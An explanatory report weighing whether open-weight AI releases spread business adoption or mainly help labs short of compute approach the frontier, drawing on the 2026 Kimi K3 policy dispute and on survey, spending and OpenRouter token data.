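# Do open-weight model releases spread AI use, or mainly help labs short of compute approach the frontier?

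## What is being claimed about open weights

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that others can download them and run the model on computers they choose. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China release models this way, as do Meta and Nvidia in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models closed, so customers can use them but can't get a copy. Supporters say open releases spread AI through the economy. Sceptics reply that most companies get what they need from a closed model, and that open releases mainly help developers who could not have afforded to train such a model themselves.

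### Weights, and what publishing them allows

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside that function, and training adjusts them until the outputs are good. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). Training takes a great deal of computing power, but anyone with a copy of the finished weights can skip it.

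Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. With a closed model, the developer or one of its cloud partners does this on its own computers. Users reach the model through an app or an API, which lets their software send requests to it. Anyone who has the weights file of an open-weight model and enough chips can run inference themselves.

Running a large open-weight model can take many chips. At half a byte per weight, K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than an office computer's memory, so a company that wants a model this size may well rent it from a hosting firm. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its few Chinese-origin models only through approved US-based providers, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. For the company, renting is much like using a closed model through an API, except that several hosts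 can offer the same open-weight model and compete on price, and the developer cannot take it away.

Anyone with the weights can also change them. Developers make a model in stages. Pretraining, the first large run on general text, builds the model's basic capabilities and is the stage that needs large concentrations of chips. Post-training covers everything after that and refines how the model handles particular tasks. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, explains this division in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) ("SI", for superintelligence, is the outlet's term for AI). Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen task or dataset, such as a company's old support tickets, and is usually much smaller than the original training.

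Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It doesn't require the other model's weights, so a lab can distil a closed model through its API, with or without the owner's permission. If a lab caught up by distilling a closed model, open-weight releases don't explain how it caught up.

An open-weight release also gives outsiders less than an open-source one. James Landay, a computer scientist who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), told Stanford HAI that releasing only the weights is "open distribution". Outsiders can run the model but cannot see what data went into it or how the developer built it. His institute reserves the term "open source AI" for releases that meet the top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which requires the developer to publish the code, the tooling, and the training data or an auditable account of it.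 Few large developers come close to meeting that standard. Some open weights also carry conditions. Under some newer Chinese licences, large commercial users must negotiate a separate agreement, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) noted in a joint report with the House select committee on China.

### Two senses of "diffusion"

People who say that open weights "diffuse" AI usually mean adoption, in which more people and organisations use AI. The word can also mean capability spread, in which more developers can build models of a given strength. A release can increase either one without the other.

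An open-weight release can spread AI use without helping other developers catch up, or help them catch up without spreading use. Suppose a lab publishes a small model that runs on a laptop, and a rural clinic with a poor internet connection and a duty to keep patient records on site starts using it to summarise notes. AI use has spread, but no developer has gained anything, since they all have better models already. Now suppose a lab publishes a very strong model, and a start-up with few chips post-trains it for programming and sells the result to programmers who were already paying for a closed coding assistant. The start-up now has a strong model of its own, but the number of people using AI hasn't changed.

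The American companies under discussion in Washington divide in roughly the same way. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent, an example of a business using AI. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, so the release helped it become a model developer. According to Hindustan Times, Representative John Moolenaar, whose committee wrote to both companies, spoke of "the diffusion of Chinese open-weight models" without distinguishing between these two uses.

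### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July and promised to publish the weights on the 27th. Lawfare reported that the model ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, second on the Vals AI index and first on a leaderboard for web programming. But Moonshot said that K3 still trailed the most powerful proprietary models. British and American government evaluators then jointly tested its cyber capabilities and found them significantly below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

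The rankings alarmed officials. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) was the first to report that K3 had revived efforts inside the administration to impose de facto bans on Chinese open models. Officials had considered the options the year before, and Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models* lists several. The Commerce Department could put Chinese labs on its Entity List, after which American firms would probably need a licence to use their technology. Security agencies could issue a public warning. The president could make American hosts of Chinese models legally responsible for security failures. The Commerce Department had also circulated draft supply-chain rules, which the administration dropped because some officials thought heavy regulation would slow American innovation.

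Four days later, a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by early August. The signatories argue that the United States should judge its lead in AI by whether it builds an open ecosystem that "diffuses into every sector", including factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms. They say an organisation with open weights can start from a strong model "without training one from scratch" and avoid paying for the most capable models to do routine work. They add that competition among developers and hosts pushes prices down and that customers no longer depend on a single supplier. They concede that nobody can recall released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that defenders against cyberattacks need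 models as capable as the attackers'. They also defend distillation as an ordinary technique, while granting that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern.

The letter's phrase about not training from scratch covers both senses of diffusion. Open weights save a large sum for a developer that would otherwise have had to train its own model. A hospital that would never have trained one avoids no training cost, though it may gain from a lower price. The letter contains no figures on the developer's savings or the hospital's gain.

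Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has elsewhere called open weights a "red herring", replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He agreed with the signatories that open weights expand access, give customers more control, and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He did not accept that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers.

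Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has. He argued that this danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and that the worst model might be one a lab trains in secret for an army. He also worries about criminals or terrorists using powerful models for cyber or biological attacks. For these attacks, he thinks open weights may well be riskier than closed models, because their guardrails are weak and release is permanent. But he thinks banning American businesses from using open weights would not affect the people he is worried about. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He says distillation takes far less computing power than training from scratch, and so can bring Chinese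 labs to within a few months of the American frontier.

Amodei's position differs from the sceptical claim at the start of this section. He accepts much of what supporters say about access, and he says labs short of chips keep up by using smuggled chips and the outputs of closed models, neither of which depends on published weights.

Both camps have money at stake. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) pointed out that wider use of any kind of AI sells more of Nvidia's chips. Closed developers have to recover the cost of training from customers who might otherwise use something cheaper. The letter's signatories include cloud companies, firms such as Together AI and Fireworks AI whose business is hosting open models, and DoorDash, which routes some internal tasks through Kimi. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, was among those who accused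 Anthropic of using safety to protect its business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American labs from competition but denied that this was his aim. OpenAI's position is less clear. It signed the letter late, yet New York Times reporting, cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, had both OpenAI and Anthropic pressing for restrictions on Chinese rivals as they prepared to go public.

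### What Washington has decided since

The administration backed away from a general ban within weeks. The Decoder reported that senior officials had debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a prohibition on American cloud companies dealing with the Chinese developers, but turned to making American models more competitive after the outcry from Silicon Valley. In early August the White House settled on a framework for cooperation with developers before they release their most capable models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework specifies that nothing in it restricts open models after release, and it leaves the use of Chinese models to separate negotiations.

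Restrictions on use have so far applied only to the government's own systems, and mainly to one company. An order that the Department of Homeland Security made public on 20 October requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove them, along with other vendors' tools that incorporate DeepSeek's technology (ExecutiveGov, *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*, 2026). *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), a guide for government contractors from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes parallel orders from the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence. The civilian order names no other Chinese developer, although in September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency had accused six of them, including Moonshot and Alibaba, of large-scale distillation of American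 models.

Private companies can still use Chinese weights in their ordinary business. In mid-November officials were discussing a rule requiring companies to disclose such use on their websites, though it was unclear whether the idea had much support. On 20 November the two House committees went further and recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and the sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. The ban is one of twelve non-binding proposals described in Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

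The government has moved faster on chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted American chips through data centres in third countries (ETV Bharat, *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI*, 2026). A week later it added Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, and six other Southeast Asian firms to the Entity List (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence act, but Congress had not yet passed the act (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). So policy has followed Amodei's diagnosis more closely than that of the officials who wanted to keep the models out.

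### Two propositions

The dispute leaves two factual claims that evidence can test:

- **Proposition A:** open-weight releases cause substantial additional adoption, meaning AI use that would not have happened had the developers kept the weights to themselves.
- **Proposition B:** open-weight releases substantially help compute-constrained labs, those with far fewer chips than the leaders through lack of money or through export controls, to approach the frontier.

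Open-weight releases could both spread AI use and help labs short of compute approach the frontier, since a clinic and a start-up lab can use the same weights. They could also do neither, if most users of open weights would otherwise have paid for a closed model and most labs that caught up did so by other means.

Market share is weak evidence that open-weight releases spread AI use. Suppose a hundred companies use AI, thirty of them on open-weight models. If twenty-eight of those thirty would otherwise have paid for a closed model, the releases added only two AI users and saved the other twenty-eight companies money. Market share can also understate the effect. If competition from open models forces closed developers to cut their prices, some businesses will start using AI on a closed model, and they will add to the closed models' share. Supporting the claim requires some estimate of what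 users would have done without the releases.

If only a small share of businesses use open weights, that would count against the broader claims that open weights reach every sector, but it would not establish B, because it would not show that labs gain from them. Evidence for B has to show that particular labs started from weights someone else released and got further than their own chips would have taken them. The strength of Kimi K3 is not such evidence by itself. Moonshot released K3's weights, which can help its rivals but does not explain how Moonshot trained so strong a model. Moonshot credits changes to the model's architecture, while American officials accuse it of distilling a closed model. Under either explanation, K3's strength did not come from weights that another lab had published.

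## What company surveys and spending records show

Estimates published in 2026 put the open-weight share of business AI at between 4% and 79%. The range is wide mainly because some researchers measure spending, some measure the work that models do, and others count everyone who uses an open-weight model at all. Keenable's *There is no single open-vs-proprietary share*, a table that an automated research service compiled from publishers' pages, lists fifteen such figures going back to 2023.

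### Spending, usage and users

A share of spending is the part of companies' model bills that pays for open-weight models. A share of usage is the part of the work that open-weight models do. Surveys usually measure that work in workloads, separate jobs such as answering customers or searching contracts. Hosting companies measure it in tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write and that sellers charge for. A share of firms is the proportion of companies that use at least one open-weight model, even if only once a month.

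The three can differ greatly in the same market. In a hypothetical market, four firms each process 100 million tokens a month. Closed models cost $3 per million tokens and open-weight models cost $1.

| Firm | Open-weight tokens | Closed tokens | Open-weight bill | Closed bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 million | $0 | $300 |
| B | 10 million | 90 million | $10 | $270 |
| C | 30 million | 70 million | $30 | $210 |
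| D | 60 million | 40 million | $60 | $120 |
| All four | 100 million | 300 million | $100 | $900 |

Three of the four firms use open-weight models, which account for 10% of total spending and 25% of tokens. All four use closed models. The headlines "three in four companies choose open models" and "closed models take 90% of the market" would both be true here, because the first counts firms and the second measures spending.

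The share of firms using open-weight models can be smaller than those models' share of tokens. Vercel, which helps developers build and run applications, gives them access to hundreds of models through a gateway. In June 2026, open-weight models handled 29% of the gateway's tokens, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers had one in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). A small number of heavy users can produce that pattern. By September, open-weight models handled more than 71% of tokens but accounted for about 23% of estimated spending, the investment newsletter Banyan Hill reported in *Chart of the Week*.

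### Menlo Ventures' surveys

Menlo Ventures, an American venture-capital firm, has published estimates of business use since 2023, the longest series available. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it gains if buyers and other investors believe closed models dominate. It also has a stake in OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to both open and closed models.

Menlo Ventures asks people who buy or build AI systems what share of their workloads uses each model, and gives more weight to respondents with larger applications. In its 2024 survey, open models had 19% of enterprise use. By the middle of 2025 their share was 13%, based on a survey of technical staff at very large companies and start-ups (Menlo Ventures, 2025). Menlo's year-end report, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), put it at 11%.

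Menlo Ventures said the first drop happened because open models trailed the best closed ones in performance, companies found them hard to deploy, and many did not want to use APIs from Chinese developers, who had made most of the recent strong open models. One respondent's company had tested Llama and DeepSeek early on, then moved all its production work to closed models because the open ones "couldn't keep up". Price mattered less than one might expect. Only 11% of the builders in the survey had changed vendor in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor. When a model's price fell, they usually moved to the newest model instead of taking the saving.

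Price had seemed more important a year earlier. In Menlo's 2024 report, as quoted by Willison (2024), 44% of organisations moving to a new model cited price, about as many as cited security (46%) or performance (42%). The two results don't necessarily conflict, because an organisation can cite price as a reason and still pay for the best model.

Tully and colleagues linked the second drop to Meta, which had not released a major new version of Llama since April. Llama was still the open-weight model that enterprises used most. Chinese models accounted for about 1% of enterprise API use, or roughly a tenth of the open-weight share, even though start-ups were adopting them quickly.

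A survey by another investor, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gave a similar picture of large companies at the start of 2026. It polled 100 chief information officers at companies with revenue of at least $500 million. More than a third preferred closed models, and the preference was growing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*. The executives cited the faster improvement of closed models, a shortage of AI specialists on their own staff, and data security. Supporters of open weights also claim security as an advantage, since a company can keep its data on its own machines, but these executives seem to have trusted a large vendor more than themselves to run a model safely.

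### The 2026 edition

Usage has since risen after the earlier decline. *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (Menlo Ventures, 2026) reports that open models handled 19% of enterprise usage in September 2026, up from 11% a year before, but received only 4% of spending. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the same study, gives the earlier spending share as 6%. The usage share therefore rose by about three-quarters while the spending share fell by a third.

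Price differences explain how open-weight models could have a much larger share of tokens than of spending. Menlo estimates that open-weight tokens cost an average of $0.13 per million and closed-model tokens $0.70. At those prices, if open-weight models handle 19% of tokens and closed models handle the rest, open-weight models receive 4.2% of spending, which matches Menlo's figure.

Use of closed models also grew very fast. Open-weight token use rose 22.5-fold in the year and closed use 12.1-fold, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), another Chinese account of the study. Closed models started from a base eight times as large, so they added more than four times as many tokens as open-weight models.

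A year after Menlo described enterprises as wary of Chinese models, those models accounted for 89% of American companies' spending on open models. Moonshot's Kimi had 61%, DeepSeek 15% and Zhipu's GLM 11%, while Llama had fallen to 7%, as 岳 reported. Menlo attributed the growth in use to low prices and the control companies get by adapting a model to their own business, according to 观察者网.

| Survey date | Respondents | What Menlo reported | Open share |
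|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | More than 450 executives, US and Europe | Models in production | Under 15% |
| 2024 | 600 US IT decision-makers | Enterprise usage | 19% |
| June–July 2025 | 150 technical decision-makers | Workloads in production | 13% |
| November 2025 | 495 US decision-makers | Dollars, estimated from workloads | 11% |
| September 2026 | About 400 US decision-makers | Tokens | 19% |
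| September 2026 | The same | Spending | 4% |

These figures don't form a clean trend. Menlo described the 13% as a share of usage and the 11% as an approximate share of spending, although it had asked respondents much the same question both times. The 2026 edition instead gives the previous year's 11% as a share of tokens and puts the spending share for that year at 6%. Most of the apparent drop in spending share from the 2025 report's 11% to the new 4% therefore comes from the change of definition.

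The samples also changed. In 2024 Menlo polled IT managers at firms with 50 or more employees. In mid-2025 it polled people at companies with at least 5,000 employees and at start-ups that had raised at least $5 million. With 150 respondents, a figure of 13% could be off by up to about five points either way even if the sample were perfectly random. Weighting by the size of each application widens that margin, because a few heavy users can move the total. The drop from 13% to 11% is therefore too small to mean much, and some of the fall from 19% may come from the change in respondents. The rise in 2026 is more believable, because Vercel's traffic and the spending records of another company, Ramp, moved in the same direction.

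### Ramp's spending records

Ramp issues corporate cards and processes invoices for American businesses, so it can see what its customers buy. Its economists count how many pay for model-serving platforms, which offer hundreds of models, including open-weight and Chinese ones. In June 2026, 5.8% of the businesses that bought any AI paid for such a platform, up from 4.5% in January, according to *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) in the economists' newsletter, Econ Lab. The share reached 6.1% in July, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*.

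The big closed developers have far more customers. In October 44.8% of firms on Ramp paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). The actual gap is slightly wider, because the 6.1% is a share of only the firms that buy AI. Anthropic's share had nearly tripled in a year, so while some companies started buying from platforms, many more were signing up with a closed developer.

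Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told IT Brew that business spending on open-weight models was growing at a "marginal but meaningful" rate. He added that interest jumps whenever a new Chinese model makes headlines. DeepSeek caused the first jump in early 2025, and Kimi K3 caused a more recent one.

In Ramp's records, the median business using a model-serving platform spent $248 per employee on AI in June, about 23 times as much as the median business that bought any AI. Of the platform users, 93.2% also paid Anthropic, 85.8% paid OpenAI, and 96.4% paid at least one of the two. Platform users were 5.8% of AI-buying businesses, so only about two in every thousand AI-buying businesses paid a platform and neither lab. Some of those may have been Google customers. If open-weight models were bringing many companies to AI for the first time, and those companies were paying a platform to run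 them, that group should be larger. Econ Lab suggests that cheap models let heavy users do more. That would also be additional use, but it wouldn't show up in a count of customers.

Ramp's economists call their measure an imperfect proxy, and it can overcount or undercount open-weight users. If a company uses a platform to reach closed models, Ramp wrongly counts it as an open-weight user. If a company downloads Qwen and runs it on its own servers, it pays no platform, so Ramp misses it. Ramp probably also misses companies that rent an open-weight model from a general cloud provider, because the cost would be part of a much larger bill.

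Interviews with technology executives suggest that many companies are still testing open-weight models. Scott Likens, PwC's global chief AI engineer, told IT Brew that the models were among the top three subjects clients raised, but that he did not see them in use "at scale". SmartBear, a software company, was working out which prompts it could profitably send to a cheaper model. Smartsheet, which sells work-management software, was exploring some open-weight models but preferred to pay more for frontier ones while it hurried products to market. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said the businesses with most reason to be interested were those in regulated industries that need to keep data on their own machines and those whose AI products already have enough traffic for the cost per request to matter. A typical small firm buying chatbot subscriptions is in neither group.

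### Surveys of developers, and the Databricks count

Surveys of software developers give much higher numbers. In May 2026 Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their products. According to Keenable, 79% of the developers used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both kinds, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones.

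Of the developers using open models, 51% reported reaching production, against 63% of those using closed ones. Multiplying these rates by the share of developers using each type suggests that about 40% of all the developers had an open model in production and about 45% had a closed one, assuming each answer referred to the type of model in question. Open models' lead in overall use therefore disappears when experiments are excluded.

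These results don't contradict Ramp's, because Mozilla and SlashData asked individual developers what they used, while Ramp counted paying companies. A developer can download a small model for free and run it on a laptop without generating a bill that Ramp would record. Most businesses that buy AI don't build AI products, so they would not have qualified for the developer survey. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, and its survey may have attracted people who share that interest. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, which draws partly on Mozilla's work, attributes the growth of open models to cost and to the control users gain over privacy and modification.

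Databricks, which sells a platform for storing data and building AI systems with it, reported that 76% of its customers using language models had chosen at least one open model. This figure and Menlo's can both be right, just as 75% and 25% were both right for the four invented firms. Databricks counted firms, many of which used closed models as well, while Menlo estimated how much work each kind of model did.

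The Databricks data are also old, running from February 2023 to March 2024, before DeepSeek and Kimi attracted much attention in the United States. A later survey by McKinsey, Mozilla and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gives a similar impression. Of more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries, 63% said their organisation used an open-source AI model, as did 72% of those in the technology industry.

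### Companies that moved work to open models

AT&T runs about 40% of its AI workloads on open models and aims to reach 70% within a year, according to *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), in which the Chinese technology site 机器之心 summarizes a Financial Times report. The company processes about 45 billion tokens a day, and Andy Markus, its chief data and AI officer, said that at this volume cost weighs heavily in the choice of model. AT&T also tunes open models on its own data, and the tuned models match or beat closed ones on some tasks.

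In January, the dating company Tinder expected to spend about $1 million on AI over the year, but by July it was on pace to spend $10 million. Its chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, said he did not want another tenfold rise. Tinder has begun sending some requests from ordinary users to open-weight models. Kuruvila thinks current frontier models are already good enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks, which suggests that the company would gain little from using a better closed model for that work but would save money with a cheaper model of the same quality.

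Other companies have moved particular jobs to open-weight models. Thomson Reuters built a model on Alibaba's Qwen to review documents, a task previously done by Anthropic's Claude, according to Nolan. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, had built its product on closed models and then trained a new model on top of Kimi K3. DoorDash uses Kimi for some internal tasks. Digital Realty, a data-centre company, uses an open-weight model for an internal chat system and chooses between that and closed models according to how sensitive the data is, 机器之心 reported. It does this to protect customer data, which it does not send to outside frontier models.

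Tinder and Thomson Reuters both describe moving work from a closed model to an open-weight one. Digital Realty's case could be different. If a company would never send certain data to an outside developer, its only options for that work may be an open-weight model or no AI.

Examples of companies switching to open models don't establish market share, however many there are. Reporters covering switching talk to companies that have switched, and a company that stays with its closed model has little reason to announce it. By AlphaSense's count, executives and analysts mentioned open models on earnings calls and at investor meetings about six times as often in August and September 2026 as a year earlier, but a company can mention open models without using them.

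The figures also use different units. AT&T's 40% is a share of workloads, so summarising a few reports a week counts the same as processing every customer call. The open share of its tokens is above 40% if AT&T moved its simple, high-volume jobs to open models first, and below 40% if it moved many small ones.

Even a company as large as AT&T hardly affects the total, so moving another 30% of its work would not visibly change a national share. AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day, or about 1.35 trillion a month. According to 观察者网, Menlo estimates open-weight use alone at about 2,900 trillion a month, more than two thousand times as much.

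That comparison also gives reason to doubt Menlo's estimate. If open-weight models handle 19% of tokens, the total is about 15,000 trillion tokens a month, or roughly 11,000 times what AT&T uses. Software firms running coding agents all day may account for most of that, but if they don't, the estimate is far too high. Even if an error in the total doesn't distort the shares, it is a reason to treat them as approximate.

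### How far to trust the figures

The largest gap in the spending data is use on a company's own machines. A company running an open-weight model there pays for chips, electricity and engineers, and none of that appears as a payment for tokens. The data can also miss rented use. When Tully and colleagues added up the generative AI market in 2025, they left out model-serving businesses such as Fireworks and the equivalent services at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Respondents to Menlo's question about workloads can report a model wherever it runs, so their answers should include some self-hosted use, but Menlo then converts those answers into a market share using API activity.

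Falling prices make spending an even poorer guide to use. On Ramp, businesses' spending on tokens grew by only 1.5% across August and September 2026 while the number of tokens kept rising, and the average price fell by 21% in October, according to Freedom Bunker. A company that moves half its work from a closed model to an open-weight one at a fifth of the price still spends more than 80% of its model budget on the closed model. Spending shares help show which developers can pay for their next model, but tokens or workloads are a better measure of how much open-weight models are used.

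The people who pay for surveys also influence who answers them. Menlo, which owns part of Anthropic, put Anthropic first in late 2025, with 40% of enterprise spending on language models against OpenAI's 27%. A few weeks later, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, from the OpenAI investor a16z, put OpenAI first with about 56%. Each investor chose a method that favored the company it had invested in, though neither necessarily cheated. Menlo measured API use and included start-ups, many of which build on Anthropic's models, while a16z polled the largest companies, where OpenAI's chatbots were strong.

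Vendors on the other side have done the same. In August 2023 Predibase, which sold tools for customising open models, reported that nearly 77% of the executives and engineers it polled either did not use or did not plan to use commercial models in production. Three months later Menlo found that more than 85% of the models in production were closed. Predibase had polled only 150 people, and its figure combined current use with plans.

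### A range for late 2026

Menlo's September 2026 survey is the best starting point for American companies, because it covers both usage and spending in the same market. It probably understates the open-weight share, since it misses self-hosted use and Menlo has a stake in Anthropic. If it missed as many open-weight tokens as it found, open-weight models would handle 38 tokens for every 81 that closed models handle, or 32% of the total. Their share of spending would be 8% if the missing tokens were priced at what hosts charge. The sample could also overstate the open-weight share. If the true share of tokens were 15%, open-weight models would account for about 3% of spending.

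Open-weight models therefore plausibly account for about 15% to 33% of American enterprises' AI usage in late 2026 and 3% to 8% of their AI spending. Vercel's 71% is far above that usage range, but it describes one gateway whose customers are developers who choose a model for each request. Menlo's 4% and Ramp's small customer counts are consistent with open-weight models doing a fifth or more of the work, so they don't justify calling these models negligible.

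The share of companies using any open-weight model is much less certain. It is probably above the 6% that Ramp found paying for model-serving platforms, because some companies host models themselves or rent them from a general cloud provider. The evidence gives no good upper limit, because the surveys that found 63% and 79% went to technology leaders and developers already building with AI, and most companies employ few such people.

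## What token traffic and download counts show

Surveys depend on people knowing which models their company uses. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, can count the tokens that pass through it, and Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open weights, can count downloads. Each count covers only part of the market, and OpenRouter's customers are unusually likely to use open-weight models.

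### OpenRouter and its logs

OpenRouter gives developers access to more than 300 models through a single API. Developers specify a model in each request, which OpenRouter forwards to a company that runs that model. If several hosts offer the same open-weight model, OpenRouter by default spreads requests among them according to price. In late 2025, it charged users the hosts' prices plus a 5.5% fee on the credit they bought, according to Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025).

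a16z's *The State of AI* reports that more than five million developers, from companies to hobbyists, use the service. Over half of the usage comes from outside the United States, though more than 80% of the tokens are in English.

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic, mostly from the year to November 2025. They work for OpenRouter and a16z, one of its investors, so they stand to gain if customers use many models and need a service to switch between them.

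The researchers could see the model, number of tokens, time and account billing region that OpenRouter logs for each request, but not the text. They labelled a model open if its weights were public, and Chinese if its developer was in mainland China, Hong Kong or Taiwan. Their data on what people used the models for came from a much smaller sample. Some users let OpenRouter analyse their prompts in return for a discount, and a Google classifier reads up to the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25% of prompts and assigns each a topic. Companies with confidential data would probably refuse to share their prompts, so the topic figures may under-represent business use.

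Over the year, open-weight models' share of tokens rose to about a third. Chinese open models' share ranged from 1.2% in one week of late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, and averaged 13.0%. Open models from other countries averaged 13.7%, and closed models from outside China averaged about 70%. Use of open models jumped when strong new ones were released and remained higher afterwards, which the researchers take as evidence that the models were being used for production work.

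Much of the open-weight use had little to do with business. Role-play, which covers interactive fiction, games and chats with invented characters, made up about 52% of open-weight tokens, and programming made up another 15% to 20%. Chinese open models were used more for technical work, with 33% of their tokens going to role-play and 39% to programming and technology. Closed models still handled most of the programming on the platform.

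Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that role-players like open models partly because content filters constrain those models less. Some of this use could be additional adoption, since a closed developer might refuse the same requests. But closed models handled 42% of role-play tokens in late 2025, so many role-players evidently found a closed model adequate.

### Chinese models in 2026

Monthly traffic on OpenRouter grew about eighteenfold in eleven months, from 21 trillion tokens in September 2025 to more than 380 trillion, according to Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026). Chinese models have led American ones almost every day since about 19 March 2026. Free Chinese models accounted for only about 10% of traffic, so free access doesn't explain the lead.

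American companies on OpenRouter also shifted toward Chinese models. These models had taken more than 30% of their traffic every week since 8 February and had reached 46% at times, compared with an average of 11% the previous year, according to CNBC figures cited in The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. Park (2026), in *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46%*, describes the same figures as enterprise use and gives 4.5% for the first half of 2025.

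Other reports from the same month give higher figures. Bloomberg put the share at roughly 60% of American companies' tokens, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). A chart in Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* shows the share at about 58%, three times its mid-January level, after a brief rise to 63% in the first week of July. CNBC published on 7 July, so a week or two's difference in timing doesn't easily explain the gap. The news organisations may have defined "US companies" differently. Both series rise steeply, but the early-summer level could have been anywhere from 46% to 63%.

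Among all users, the Chinese share has since ranged from about half to two-thirds. Fortune (2026) put it above 60% in August. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) appear to count tokens for only the busiest models, so the shares calculated from their totals are minimums. The latest report, DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*, says DeepSeek processed 100 trillion tokens in one week.

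| Period | Whose traffic | Share handled by Chinese models | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024–November 2025 | All users | 13% on average, open models only | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| February–early July 2026 | US companies | 30% to 46% | The Decoder, from CNBC |
| Mid-July 2026 | US companies | About 58% | Wallstreetcn |
| August 2026 | All users | More than 60% | Fortune |
| 5–11 October 2026 | All users | At least 50% | Global Times |
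| 16–22 November 2026 | All users | At least 53% | Yicai Global |
| About 1 December 2026 | All users | About two-thirds | DonanımHaber |

The gap between Chinese models and those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is smaller when measured in requests instead of tokens. In the October week, Chinese models received about 48% of requests and the three U.S. companies together received 40.3%, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026).

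Some Chinese models are closed, and Nvidia and OpenAI also release open-weight models. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, Tunguz sorted OpenRouter's models by whether their weights were public and found that open-weight models generated 69.1% of the tokens he could classify.

Use of American models on OpenRouter also grew, though Chinese models accounted for most of the platform's growth. By Fortune's figures, the American share of traffic fell from about 70% to 30% in the year to August. Applying those shares to Journal du Net's totals gives a nearly eightfold rise in American models' traffic, from about 15 trillion tokens a month to about 114 trillion.

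### Why OpenRouter overstates the open share

Companies that have settled on one closed model have little reason to use OpenRouter, because they can avoid its fee by buying directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, or through their existing cloud provider. Journal du Net points out that many companies do so, and that OpenAI never led OpenRouter's monthly ranking in the year it studied, probably because customers reach its models through OpenAI's own API. OpenRouter is better suited to a developer who wants to compare the prices of forty hosts of a DeepSeek model.

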